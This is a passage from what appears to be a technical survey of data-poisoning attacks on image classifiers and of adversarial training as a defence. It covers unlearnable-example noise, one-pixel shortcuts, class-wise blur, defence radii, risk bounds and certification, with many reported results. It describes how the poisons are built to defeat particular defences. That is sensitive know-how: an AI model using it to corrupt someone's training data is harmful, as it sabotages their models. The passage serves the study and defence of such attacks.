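| NTGA | 79.46 | 82.52 | 77.53 | 57.68 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 80.56 | 83.93 | 77.77 | 60.01 |
| SEP | 80.63 | 74.34 | 72.17 | 63.22 |
| REM | 29.01 | 42.84 | 82.67 | 62.88 |

For every poison except REM, a radius of 2/255 or 4/255 works better than the matched one. The PIL row shows why, as raising the radius from 4/255 to 8/255 reduces the surviving damage from 3.1 points to 1.3 but lowers accuracy on clean data by 5.8 points. At 16/255, adversarial training lowers accuracy so much that poisoning the data makes little further difference.

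The Gaussian model shows one reason why a radius below ε can be enough. The reversing attack uses half its budget of 2η to cancel a weak feature's real correlation with the label and the other half to create a false one. The poisoned mean is therefore −η, and adversarial training discards the feature once ρ reaches η. With 10,000 weak features, clean accuracy rises from 50.0% to 84.1% at that radius, and a larger radius does not improve it further. In general, an attacker who reverses a feature with true mean m shifts its mean to m − ε, so adversarial training with a radius of ε − m discards it.

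That agrees with the best radius for P1, but the model fits the other attacks less well. In the model, the best radius after the strengthening attack is almost exactly the attack budget, whereas in the experiment the best radius for P2 was about half the budget. The model also implies that a defender needs the full radius to remove a planted pattern with no real correlation to the label, yet P5 was the easiest attack to counter. Networks may rely on a random pattern only while it is much easier to learn than the picture. If so, weakening the pattern would be enough. The comparison is loose because the model uses an ℓ∞ budget and the experiment used ℓ2.

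### Poisons built for a defender who searches too little

REM does so well at small radii because its designers aimed at them. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, chose a radius r that they expected the defender to use and then solved

minimise over θ the average of [ min over δ of max over δ′ of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ + δ′), y) ],

where the poison δ has size at most ε and the defender's perturbation δ′ has size at most r. The result is noise that keeps the loss low even after the defender has made the worst change within r. They observe that this cannot work if r is at least ε. The defender's δ′ could then cancel δ exactly, so the inner maximum would never fall below the loss on the clean image. This is the argument behind the bound, applied to one image from the attacker's side. They found that setting r to half of ε gave the most consistent protection.

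With ε = 8/255 and r = 4/255, adversarial training at 4/255 reached 48.2% accuracy, compared with 89.5% on clean data. When Fu and colleagues optimised the noise without accounting for the defender's random crops and flips, accuracy returned to 89.4%. The noise also didn't transfer to every network. They crafted it on a ResNet-18, and a DenseNet-121 still reached 81.5%, less than two points below its clean baseline.

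Later attackers also designed their poisons for a particular defence radius. *Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023) presents noise (SEM) that withstands random changes of a chosen size and generally protects best when that size equals the defender's radius. *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* (2024) offers separate versions of its poison (GUE) for different defence radii, because the plain version fails against a large radius. Zhu and colleagues compared these attacks with their own (MI-UE), which lowers mutual information. They tracked training and test accuracy during adversarial training at four radii. The table gives the resulting clean accuracies in per cent for an attack budget of 8/255.

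| Training data | Standard | ρ = 2/255 | ρ = 4/255 | ρ = 6/255 | ρ = 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 94.45 | 91.95 | 89.77 | 87.54 | 85.10 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 11.21 | 22.48 | 88.14 | 85.48 | 82.70 |
| GUE (plain) | 12.04 | 17.66 | 71.21 | 86.54 | 84.37 |
| SEM | 14.78 | 19.41 | 29.77 | 86.82 | 85.99 |
| REM | 22.94 | 30.64 | 39.45 | 81.91 | 85.99 |
| MI-UE | 9.95 | 17.39 | 31.79 | 45.55 | 70.56 |
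| ENTF | 91.96 | 81.38 | 77.95 | 76.84 | 75.72 |

Raising the defender's budget from 4/255 to 6/255 increases accuracy by 57 points on SEM data and 42 points on REM data. A defender who searches 4/255 around an image that the attacker has moved by 8/255 leaves up to 4/255 of the change in place, which can be enough to ruin a model. When Zhu and colleagues gave MI-UE a total budget of 4/255, standard training on the resulting data reached 10.5% accuracy, which is close to guessing.

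MI-UE still lowers accuracy by 14.5 points at the matched radius, far more than the other poisons that Tao and colleagues or Liu and colleagues tested against a matched baseline. The defended network therefore almost certainly had not reached low adversarial risk on the poisoned data. ENTF shows the opposite pattern from the rest because it targets adversarial training itself. It lowers accuracy by only 2.5 points under standard training but by 9.4 under adversarial training at 8/255, so a defender facing ENTF would do best without adversarial training.

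The customary defence budget of 8/255 can also be too small. Fu and colleagues doubled the attack budget to 16/255 and kept the defence at 8/255. Accuracy fell only slightly from the clean baseline of 84.8% under adversarial poisoning, to 82.6%, but it dropped to 64.7% under error-minimising noise and 36.4% under REM.

Adversarial training with a small radius can succeed in one laboratory and fail in another, even against poisons that were not designed to defeat it. At 2/255, it reached 90.5% on adversarial poisoning in Fu and colleagues' experiment, 80.6% in Liu and colleagues' and 22.5% in Zhu and colleagues'. On error-minimising noise, it reached 71.4%, 87.0% and 52.8% respectively. All three groups used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and nominally the same attacks with the same budget, so the differences must come from how they crafted the noise or trained the network. At 4/255, their results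 are within about four points of each other on both poisons.

### A ball of the wrong shape

The theorem works with any distance, but if the defender uses the wrong one, the ball they train on may not contain the clean data. Tao and colleagues showed this on MNIST-CIFAR, a dataset whose images stack a handwritten zero on a car or a one on a truck. They treat the digits as poison added to the cars and trucks. Shah and colleagues, who created the dataset, had tried adversarial training with an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3, and it did not help. A VGG-16 trained this way scored 100.0% on ordinary test images but 51.6% after the digits were shuffled, so it had learned only the digits.

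With colour values between 0 and 1, a change of 0.3 leaves a white stroke on a black background easy to read, and a zero cannot become a one. The same ball allows changes to the car or truck nearly ten times the usual limit of 8/255. The defender thus searched too little in the half with the shortcut and too much in the half with the useful picture. Tao and colleagues replaced the ball with

‖x_m − x′_m‖∞ + ∞ · ‖x_c − x′_c‖∞ ≤ 1,

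where x_m is the digit half and x_c is the other half. The digit can now change into anything, while the infinite weight forbids any change to the car or truck. With the digits shuffled, the VGG-16 then scored 91.2%, a ResNet-50 88.6% and a DenseNet-121 90.8%.

The repair depended on knowing exactly where the shortcut was. It also lowered the VGG-16's accuracy on ordinary MNIST-CIFAR images from 99.9% to 91.3%, because the digits predict the label in those images. Whether that counts as a loss depends on which half of the image the defender wants the model to use.

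For noise spread over a whole image, the choice between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ seems to matter much less than the theory suggests. A change of 16/255 in every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of about 3.5. Fu and colleagues trained with an ℓ2 radius of only 0.39 and still reached 82.6% accuracy on error-minimising noise of up to 16/255, compared with 89.9% on clean data. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 gave 64.7%.

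The reverse mismatch, where the attacker has an ℓ2 budget and the defender uses an ℓ∞ one, does just as little harm in Liu and colleagues' tests of synthetic class-wise noise with an ℓ2 budget of 1. The defender would need an ℓ∞ radius of 1 for any guarantee, since the attacker could put the whole change into a single colour value. Noise spread evenly over the image, however, changes each value by only 4.6/255. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 reached 84.7% accuracy, less than two points below the clean baseline.

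### Single pixels and blurred classes

An attacker can instead choose changes that look harmless but lie far outside the usual norm balls. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel per image, with the same position and colour throughout a class. For each class, they tried all 1,024 positions with each of eight extreme colours and kept the combination that gave a large and consistent change across the class's images. The search takes about 30 seconds for the whole dataset.

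Standard training on these images reached 15.6% accuracy, and adversarial training with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 reached only 11.1%. The changed pixel can move across the entire colour range, so the defender's ball does not contain the original image. Adversarial training at this radius also weakens faint features while leaving the bright pixel almost intact, which probably explains why it lowered accuracy further.

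Random augmentation, by contrast, raised accuracy. Cutout, which blanks out a random square in each training image, raised it to 61.7%, and combining Cutout with RandAugment, a set of random image transformations, raised it to 79.7%. These augmentations help less against error-minimising noise, which covers the whole image. There, Cutout reached 25.8% accuracy, the two together 36.3% and RandAugment alone 51.7%, compared with 19.6% for standard training. Wu and colleagues therefore added the single pixel to images that already carried error-minimising noise, and none of the nine training strategies they tried on these images exceeded 46.2% accuracy.

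A one-pixel change is large under the ℓ∞ norm but small, at most 3, under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the changes to all colour values. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues trained with an ℓ1 radius of about 3.9 and still had 93.6% accuracy on clean data. In principle, using that radius restores the guarantee against every one-pixel attack with little loss of accuracy. But the defender's search would have to find changes concentrated in a single pixel, and the usual gradient steps are badly suited to that because they move every colour value by the same amount.

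Blurring is harder to fit into any ℓp ball. *CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023) gives each class its own small random filter and convolves every image in the class with it, replacing each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbours. A network can then recognise the class from the type of blur. On CIFAR-10, standard training reached 18.5% accuracy, ℓ∞ adversarial training with a radius of 4/255 reached 44.4%, and ℓ2 adversarial training reached 51.1%.

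The filters change each colour value by about 22/255 on average, according to Liu and colleagues, so the Euclidean length of the whole change is at least 4.8. When they limited the changes to 8/255, standard training recovered to 87.5% accuracy. The attack therefore depends on numerically large changes, although these follow the edges of the picture and look like slight blur.

The theorem would cover this attack if the defender searched over all the images that could have produced the blurred one. Sadasivan and colleagues tried something similar, a form of adversarial training that learns a filter for each class to reverse the blur. It did not defeat the attack at their chosen blur strength or at a stronger one. A suitable set of changes is therefore not enough if training cannot reach low adversarial risk over it.

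### Choosing a radius in practice

Without clean data, a defender cannot tell which poison they face, so it makes sense to compare radii by their worst results. Liu and colleagues tested eight poisons, and the lowest accuracy was 29.0% at a radius of 2/255, 42.8% at 4/255, 71.7% at 8/255 and 57.7% at 16/255. Average accuracy was also highest at 8/255, but only by about a percentage point over 4/255. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison of ten poisons, the lowest accuracy was 70.6% at 8/255 and 45.6% at 6/255. Against most poisons, a smaller radius gives higher accuracy, but against a few it lowers accuracy so much that the matched radius is the safer choice.

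A defender who does not know ε can use the largest budget that seems plausible. If the images look normal, 8/255 is a reasonable starting point, because most published attacks keep to it. Doubling the radius to 16/255 as a precaution lowers accuracy on clean data by 20 points. Defenders who also need protection against adversarial examples at test time may still want a larger radius than clean accuracy alone would justify.

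Fu and colleagues found that as the defence radius grew, the adversarial training loss on data with error-minimising noise approached the loss on clean data. An unusually low loss at a given radius therefore suggests that the radius is too small and the network is still using a shortcut. To judge whether the loss is unusually low, the defender needs to know roughly what loss to expect from similar clean data.

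Clean validation images make the choice much easier. The defender can train at several radii, including zero, and keep the model with the highest accuracy on these images. If there are k models and n independent clean images from D, then with probability at least 1 − α every measured accuracy is within

√( ln(2k/α) / (2n) )

of the true one. For five models, 1,000 images and 95% confidence, that is about 5 points. The margin is too wide to settle small differences between radii, but easily narrow enough to expose a collapse to 30%. Unlike the adversarial-risk bound, this guarantee requires no assumption about the attacker's budget or norm.

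The validation images must come from a source that the attacker could not alter. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on error-minimising noise classified 99.99% of the poisoned images correctly, while one trained on clean data classified 94.0% correctly. Selecting by accuracy on poisoned images would therefore favour the useless model. *Stable Unlearnable Example* similarly reports that stopping training early based on a poisoned validation set raised test accuracy by only 4%.

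With clean images, the defender can also compare adversarial training with other kinds of defence. On the one-pixel data, even a defender who had never heard of the attack would have found that random augmentation (79.7%) worked far better than ℓ∞ adversarial training (11.1%).

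## How tight is the guarantee, and what does it leave out?

Even when the budgets match, the theorem gives only an upper bound on clean risk, and for real networks that bound is loose. The simplest case is unpoisoned data. An attacker may change nothing, so D̂ can equal D, and the theorem then guarantees only that a network's clean accuracy is at least as high as its accuracy under attack. In 2022, Tao and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 and tested it with AutoAttack, a strong combination of several attacks, at a radius of 8/255. The network correctly classified 82.17% of the clean test images and 46.99% of the attacked ones, so the bound guarantees only about 47% accuracy on clean images.

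### Where the slack comes from

The gap is similar on the other datasets in the same experiments, again without any poison.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Slack (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.17 | 46.99 | 35.18 |
| SVHN | 93.95 | 50.50 | 43.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.15 | 24.30 | 31.85 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.34 | 18.54 | 30.80 |

For the 0–1 loss, the slack has a simple form. If x̂ is the poisoned copy of a clean input x, then

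R_adv(f, D̂, ε) − R(f, D) = P( f is right at x but wrong somewhere within ε of x̂ ).

When f is wrong at x, both risks count the error, because x lies in the ball around x̂. The two risks differ only on inputs that f gets right but could be made to get wrong, which are 35% of the test images on clean CIFAR-10. The bound has to count these as errors because a defender who sees only D̂ cannot rule out that the originals lie at the nearby points where f is wrong.

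The same calculation does not work for the networks that Tao and colleagues trained on poisoned data. They measured robustness on clean test images, which estimates R_adv(f, D, ε), whereas the theorem requires R_adv(f, D̂, ε), the risk on attacked versions of the poisoned images. The two can differ widely, as they do in the Gaussian model with 10,000 weak features when the attacker strengthens every feature, including the strong one, by the full budget of 0.02. Adversarial training then recovers the ideal weights, and clean accuracy is 92.1%. On the poisoned data, an adversary can at worst undo the attacker's changes, so accuracy under attack is also 92.1% and the bound is exact. On clean data, accuracy under attack is 49.4%, and using that figure in the theorem would understate the guaranteed accuracy by about 43 percentage points.

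### The worst an attacker can do

The right-hand side of the bound depends on D̂, which the attacker chooses. A limit that holds before anyone has seen the attack follows from the triangle inequality. Let f* be the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk on the poisoned data at radius ε, and let g be any other classifier that the defender could have chosen. Then

R(f*, D) ≤ R_adv(f*, D̂, ε) ≤ R_adv(g, D̂, ε) ≤ R_adv(g, D, 2ε).

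The first step is the theorem, and the second holds because f* has the lowest risk. For the third, any point within ε of x̂ is within 2ε of x, since x̂ is itself at most ε from x. A search at radius 2ε around the clean input therefore covers everything that a search at radius ε around the poisoned one could find. The chain holds for every g, including the best one, so

R(f*, D) ≤ min R_adv(g, D, 2ε) over all g.

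After exact adversarial training, clean risk under any attack within the budget is at most the lowest adversarial risk that any available classifier achieves on the clean data at twice the budget. In the four-point example this limit is 1/2, because at a radius of 0.6 every negative point's ball meets every positive point's ball. The limit is much lower in the Gaussian model with η = 0.01. At a radius of 4η the best classifier uses only the strong feature, whose mean shrinks from 1 to 0.96, so clean accuracy is at least 83.1% for any number of weak features. This is one percentage point below the 84.1% that adversarial training keeps when the attacker only shifts the class means.

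If the defender uses a radius ρ larger than ε, the same steps give a limit of min R_adv(g, D, ρ + ε), which is never lower than the limit for ρ = ε. If ρ is smaller than ε, the first step fails. Setting ρ = ε therefore gives the best worst-case guarantee, although smaller radii often give better accuracy against particular poisons.

Since the perturbations leave labels unchanged, the theorem also holds within each class, but the 2ε limit does not. The classifier f* minimises the average risk, so it may do badly on one class to do better on others. Tao and colleagues (2021) mention that adversarial training may widen differences in accuracy between groups.

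The limit is weak for the networks people train in practice. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a ResNet-18 adversarially trained at a radius of 16/255 on clean CIFAR-10 reached only 60% clean accuracy, and its accuracy under attack at that radius must be lower still. If no available network did better, the limit would allow a clean error above 40%.

### Classes that are far apart

The limit can be zero if the classifier is unrestricted. If any two inputs with different labels are more than 4ε apart, the balls of radius 2ε around them do not overlap. Some classifier therefore labels every ball correctly and has zero adversarial risk on the clean data at radius 2ε. A defender who knew the whole poisoned distribution and could minimise adversarial risk over all classifiers would make no errors on clean data, whatever the attacker did.

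Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, describe such a classifier, which assigns an input to the class with the nearest member. If the classes are at least 2r apart, an input that has moved by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from all others, so its label does not change. They also measured the distance between classes in four image datasets, using the ℓ∞ distance with colour values between 0 and 1. Before computing the minimum distances, they excluded a few duplicated or very noisy images from SVHN and from Restricted ImageNet, a selection of ImageNet classes. The last column divides the smaller distance by four to give the attack budget below which the 4ε condition holds.

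| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Budget limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 47.0/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 13.5/255 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 6.0/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 11.5/255 |

At the usual budget of 8/255, 4ε is about 0.125. CIFAR-10 meets the condition comfortably, but SVHN does not. The clean error on SVHN could still be small, because only images in close pairs can contribute to it. Feng and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, which is far too large to meet the condition because 4ε would be 1.2 and no two images can differ by more than 1.

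These measurements were made on samples, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying distributions may contain closer pairs. But such pairs must be rare, because none of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images came within 0.220 of a training image from another class.

### A robust classifier can exist and still be hard to learn

A classifier that is perfectly robust at 16/255 exists for the known CIFAR-10 images, yet trained networks fail on more than half of new images at 8/255. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods, not from the data itself. The Gaussian model leads to a different conclusion because its two classes overlap, so no classifier can fully separate them at any radius.

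The nearest-class rule is no help in practice, because it requires knowing every image that each class could contain. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, calculate how many examples would be enough for its practical counterpart, which copies the label of the nearest training example. If a classifier with an ℓ∞ margin of δ exists for inputs with d coordinates, then

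n = 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d

examples give at least 99% accuracy under attacks of size δ/2. For CIFAR-10, with a margin of 0.106 and 3,072 colour values, that is 37 × 10^3072 images. Less data might be enough for a better method, but Prach and Lampert also prove that on some problems no method can avoid exponential growth.

In one construction, every input has d − 1 coordinates that are randomly −1 or +1, and a last coordinate of tiny magnitude δ. The label is an arbitrary function of the first d − 1 coordinates, and the sign of the last coordinate always matches the label. A model can reach perfect clean accuracy by reading the last coordinate alone. An adversary can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust model has to learn the arbitrary function instead. The training set covers at most 1/64 of the possible combinations, and the model can only guess on the rest, so no learning algorithm averages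 even 51% accuracy under attack, although a perfectly robust classifier exists.

A delusive attacker could exploit this construction by moving the last coordinate by 2δ, which reverses its sign in every training example. A model that relied on that coordinate would then misclassify every clean input. An adversarially trained model would ignore the coordinate but would still do no better than chance on almost all new inputs. The classes are far apart and the 2ε limit is zero, so all of this error comes from having too few training examples.

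Real images resemble this construction to some extent. When Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most, only about 2% of the variance remained, but a standard network still reached about 85% accuracy. A robust classifier cannot use such faint directions, because small perturbations can overwrite them. Each doubling of the training set added about five points to certified accuracy, the share of test images on which a network provably keeps the right label within an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Prach and Lampert could train one architecture to either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy by changing only the loss, so the architecture was not the cause of the lower certified accuracy. Their networks could also fit the training images robustly, so the difficulty was in generalising to new ones.

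### An objection based on linear classifiers

*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* cites the theorem but argues that adversarial training can still leave clean accuracy poor. The defender searches the balls of radius ρ around the poisoned images. If a linear classifier can correctly label every point in these balls, the paper argues, a deep network trained on them will behave much like a linear classifier. Linear classifiers fit only 46.5% of the clean CIFAR-10 images, so such a network should do badly on clean data.

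The situation this objection assumes cannot arise on CIFAR-10 when the budgets match. The set that the defender searches includes the clean originals, so a linear classifier that labelled the whole set correctly would also label every clean training image correctly, and no linear classifier comes close to doing that.

The two theorems behind the objection are consistent with this, because in both the attacker has a larger budget than the defender. In one, the poison's radius is four times the defender's. That theorem's conditions are demanding. For a dataset with the size and dimensions of CIFAR-10, they require a defence radius of at least 0.19, so the poison could change each colour value by about three quarters of the full range, which would ruin the pictures.

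The other theorem is closer to practice. If patterns of size γ, one for each class, make the poisoned images linearly separable, then patterns of size ρ + γ keep them separable after any change the defender can make within ρ. In the paper's test, random patterns of size 8/255 let a simple linear classifier label 49,963 of the 50,000 images correctly. An attacker with a budget of 16/255 could therefore come very close to meeting the condition against a defender with a radius of 8/255. Adversarial training can also fail when the images are not linearly separable. REM defeats it at small radii but, according to the paper, never makes CIFAR-10 linearly separable.

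The measured accuracies do not contradict the bound either. Without data augmentation, adversarial training at the matched radius reached 72.7% on a class-wise pattern of 16 coloured regions, 72.1% on error-minimising noise and 72.2% on REM. That three very different poisons gave almost the same result suggests that the missing augmentation lowered accuracy from the usual 80% to 85%. With the usual random crops and flips, the same paper reports 83.3%, 84.0% and 80.7%. A counterexample would be a network that is more accurate on the poisoned images, when they are attacked over the full radius, than on their clean originals.

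The theorem alone does not ensure good accuracy. Poisons aimed at adversarial training itself exist, and they do not contradict the theorem because it bounds clean risk only by the adversarial risk that training reaches on the poisoned data, which may be high.

### When the search misses the worst point

Prach and Lampert note that computing a network's exact accuracy under attack is NP-hard in general. PGD can miss the worst point in a ball, so it makes networks look more robust than they are. For the ResNet-18 that Tao and colleagues trained on clean CIFAR-10, measured accuracy under attack was 56.63% with a single gradient step, 50.63% with 20 steps of PGD and 46.99% with AutoAttack. Even AutoAttack may miss some errors, so the true guarantee may be lower than 47%.

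A weak search during training can have a similar effect to a radius that is too small. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* compares ten-step with one-step PGD training, both without augmentation, on error-minimising noise of size 8/255. When the training radius matched the noise size, accuracy was 72.1% with ten steps and 70.8% with one. At a radius of 6/255, ten steps still gave 76.5%, but one step gave only 23.7%. The paper suggests that a few steps are enough to destroy the injected pattern, but its results support this only at the larger radius.

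Tao and colleagues suggested in 2021 that certified training, which bounds the true maximum instead of searching for it, could replace PGD. In Prach and Lampert's networks, for example, the output can never change by more than the input does, measured in Euclidean distance. If the right class leads every other by more than √2 · ε, no change of size ε can overturn the prediction. A defender could run this check on the poisoned training images, and every image that passed would have a clean original that the network provably classifies correctly. The drawback is a small radius. The 61.7% certified accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 is for an ℓ2 radius of about 0.14, less than a third of the 0.5 budget that Tao and colleagues gave their ℓ2 attacks.

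### Clean accuracy without robustness

When the training data are poisoned, the theorem does not guarantee robustness to adversarial examples at test time. A search of radius ε around the poisoned input x̂ covers the clean input x, but it may not cover all points within ε of x, because these can be up to 2ε from x̂.

Hypocritical perturbations can exploit this gap, leading a defender who checks only clean accuracy to prefer the poisoned model. In the 2022 experiments of Tao and colleagues, with both budgets at 8/255, the perturbation raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.17% to 88.07% but lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.99% to 35.44%.

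Tao and colleagues then tested whether the poisoned network relied more on non-robust features than a network trained on clean data. They slightly perturbed images until the poisoned network classified each one as a randomly chosen class, and relabelled the images with those classes, so that only non-robust features matched the labels. A new network trained on these images scored 56.8% on the original test set. When they repeated the procedure with the clean-trained network, the score was 27.5%.

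Doubling the defence budget restores a guarantee of robustness. Tao and colleagues prove that

R_adv(f, D, ε) ≤ R_adv(f, D̂, 2ε),

because every point within ε of the clean input is within 2ε of the poisoned one. A smaller increase can be enough for a particular attack. In the Gaussian model with every feature strengthened by ε, the defender needs a radius of ε + η to make the classifier drop the weak features. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 14/255 worked best against the hypocritical perturbation. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 48.63%, slightly above the figure for clean data at the usual radius, but lowered clean accuracy from 88.07% to 80.00%.

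## Can the bound be extended to average budgets, outliers and finite samples?

Tao and colleagues' theorem assumes that no input moves further than ε and that the defender knows the whole poisoned distribution. In real data, a few images may have moved much further than the rest, some may be junk, and the defender has only a sample. Each assumption can be relaxed by adding a term to the bound, though some of these terms are far too large to be useful for images.

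### A limit on the average move

Suppose the attacker may move the inputs by at most μ on average, so that W₁(D, D̂) ≤ μ, but may move any single input as far as they like. (Here μ is a distance, not the class mean of the Gaussian model.) Under the 0–1 loss, every classifier f and every radius ρ then satisfy

R(f, D) ≤ R_adv(f, D̂, ρ) + μ/ρ.

*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) derives this from Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity with mean μ exceeds ρ with probability at most μ/ρ. If a coupling of D and D̂ moves points by μ on average, at most a fraction μ/ρ of its pairs are more than ρ apart. The original proof covers the other pairs, and the distant ones add at most μ/ρ to the clean error rate, even if f misclassifies them all.

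Campi and colleagues consider only the opposite case, a model trained on clean data and used on shifted data. But the distance is symmetric, so the inequality also holds when the training data are shifted instead.

The Gaussian model shows how the choice of ρ matters. The reversing attack moves every input by exactly 0.02 in ℓ∞ distance. Suppose the defender knows only that the average move is at most 0.02 and uses the classifier that relies on the strong feature alone. That classifier has a clean error of 15.9%.

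| Radius ρ | Adversarial error on poisoned data (%) | μ/ρ (%) | Bound on clean error (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 16.4 | 100.0 | none |
| 0.05 | 17.1 | 40.0 | 57.1 |
| 0.10 | 18.4 | 20.0 | 38.4 |
| 0.26 | 23.0 | 7.7 | 30.7 |
| 0.50 | 30.9 | 4.0 | 34.9 |
| 1.00 | 50.0 | 2.0 | 52.0 |

If the radius is small, many inputs may have moved further, but if it is large, the bound includes errors that the attacker probably never caused. Even at the best radius, about 13 times the average budget, the bound is nearly twice the 16.4% that the defender could guarantee if they knew that no input moved more than 0.02. On images, ρ must similarly be 20 times μ to keep the extra term to 5 percentage points, so a defender who searches within a radius of 8/255 can tolerate an average move of only 0.4/255.

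Markov's inequality is nearly exact for an attacker who leaves most inputs unchanged and moves the rest, a share just under μ/ρ, by slightly more than ρ. This would probably be a poor use of the budget against a deep network. Fowl and colleagues found that delusive attacks lose most of their effect once part of the training set is clean, so the extra term mostly covers attacks that do little harm.

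Limiting the average of a higher power of the distance gives a tighter bound. If W_p(D, D̂) ≤ μ, the same argument applied to p-th powers turns the extra term into (μ/ρ)^p. At ρ = 2μ, this is 1/2 for p = 1, 1/4 for p = 2 and about 0.001 for p = 10. As p grows, the term approaches zero for every radius ρ above μ, which leads back to the original theorem.

In a numerical example, Campi and colleagues drew 500 random points from a disc of radius 1 and used their convex hull as the model, counting any new point outside the hull as an error. With an average budget of 0.001, they tried 30 radii and got the lowest bound, 20.9%, at a radius of 0.023. This was less than twice the 11.8% error caused by the most harmful shift they constructed. The bound holds with 99.9% confidence and needs no test data, because it is calculated from the number of training points that a shift within the radius could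 turn into errors. The theory covers convex problems such as support vector regression, but not neural networks.

### A penalty in place of the search

An average budget also allows a defence that never searches for the worst point. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, it changes by at most L times the distance within each pair of the coupling, and averaging over the pairs gives

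R(f, D) ≤ R(f, D̂) + Lμ.

Farokhi (2020), in *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks*, therefore minimises the ordinary training loss plus μ times L, where L depends on the model's weights. For a linear classifier with logistic loss and fixed labels, L is at most the Euclidean norm of the weights w if the budget limits Euclidean distance, and at most the sum of their absolute values if it limits ℓ∞ distance. The defence is then ordinary norm regularisation, which practitioners already use against overfitting.

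For some losses the penalty is exact. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) cites an earlier result that, for logistic regression and support vector machines, the worst expected loss over the W₁ ball equals the average loss plus μ‖w‖. A regularised support vector machine is therefore the solution to a robust optimisation problem. The attacker approaches this worst case by moving a tiny share of the inputs extremely far. Colour values have a limited range, so for images the penalty is only an upper bound.

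Adversarial training of the same linear classifier instead subtracts ρ‖w‖ from each example's score before computing the loss, which makes little difference to an example that the classifier already gets right by a wide margin. Farokhi's penalty is the same regardless of the margins, because an attacker with an average budget can use it wherever the loss is steepest.

Farokhi also estimates how large μ should be when a share α of the training records comes from an attacker's distribution Q and the rest are clean. The mixture lies within α · W₁(Q, D) of the clean distribution D. Sampling error adds a second term, which for large sample sizes n shrinks like n^(−1/p), where p is the total number of input and output coordinates. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 input coordinates, so halving that term would take at least 2^3072 times as much data.

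Farokhi tested linear and logistic regression on wine ratings, Boston house prices and census incomes, replacing the features of some training records with random noise or changing their outputs. Under heavy poisoning, the regularised models did better on test data than the unregularised ones, but on the wine data they did worse when nothing was poisoned. This work covers corrupted training data, but not small perturbations of every input. Farokhi leaves neural networks, whose L can be very large, to future work.

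### A few points changed without limit

Now let the attacker change a share α of the examples in any way at all, including their labels, and move the others by at most ε. If the loss lies between 0 and M, then

R(f, D) ≤ R_adv(f, D̂, ε) + αM.

For the examples the attacker can perturb without limit, the loss on the clean version is at most M, and the original argument applies to the rest. Setting α = μ/ρ in this result gives the average-budget bound.

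Under the 0–1 loss, M is 1, so if 1% of the images are junk, the guarantee weakens by one percentage point. The extra term does not help against attacks such as the one-pixel shortcut, which moves every image outside the ball and makes α equal to 1. It also does not work for plain cross-entropy, which has no maximum, so the defender would have to cap the loss.

### A certificate that includes sampling error

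Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, combine small perturbations, outliers and sampling error in what they call the holistic robust loss. It is the highest expected loss over all distributions that one can reach from the training sample in two steps. The first step moves each point within the permitted perturbations, except for a share α that may go anywhere. The second step replaces the resulting distribution P by any distribution Q whose Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

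KL(P, Q) = E_P[ log( p/q ) ],

is at most r. Here p and q are the probabilities that P and Q assign to a point. The KL step allows for the chance that the sample contains too many easy examples.

The allowance r is easy to calculate for a single classifier chosen in advance. If its true error rate is b, the chance that its error rate on n independent examples is a or less, where a < b, is at most exp(−n · KL(a, b)). Here KL(a, b) is the KL divergence between coin tosses that land heads with probabilities a and b. With 50,000 examples, r = 0.00006 is enough for 95% confidence. The smallest positive value that Bennouna and colleagues tried in training, 0.05, is much more conservative and would turn a measured error of 15% into a bound of about 28%.

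A trained network is not chosen in advance, so the guarantee has to hold for all possible weights at once. Bennouna and colleagues prove that the test loss stays below the holistic robust loss, whatever the weights, with probability at least

1 − exp(−rn + O(1)).

The O(1) term does not grow with n or with the number of weights, but it is enormous for images. In full, the probability of failure is at most (4/δ)^m · exp(−rn), where δ is a small safety margin and m is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover the space of possible examples. δ can be no larger than the defender's search radius. If that radius is 8/255, covering all possible CIFAR-10 images takes at least 16^3072 balls, or about 10^3699. With m that large, the bound exceeds 1 for any realistic sample size and any useful r, so the certificate guarantees nothing.

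As stated, the result also does not cover delusive attacks, because Bennouna and colleagues assume that the small perturbations occur only at test time and that the attacker alters only a share α of the training points. But their proof adapts easily. The clean originals of the training images are an independent sample from D, and the poisoned images lie within ε of them. If the search radius and α each leave room for the margin δ, the set of distributions that the defender guards against contains D with the same probability as before. The argument does not depend on how the attacker chooses the perturbations, so it holds even if the attacker designs them after seeing the whole training set.

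### Holistic robust training in practice

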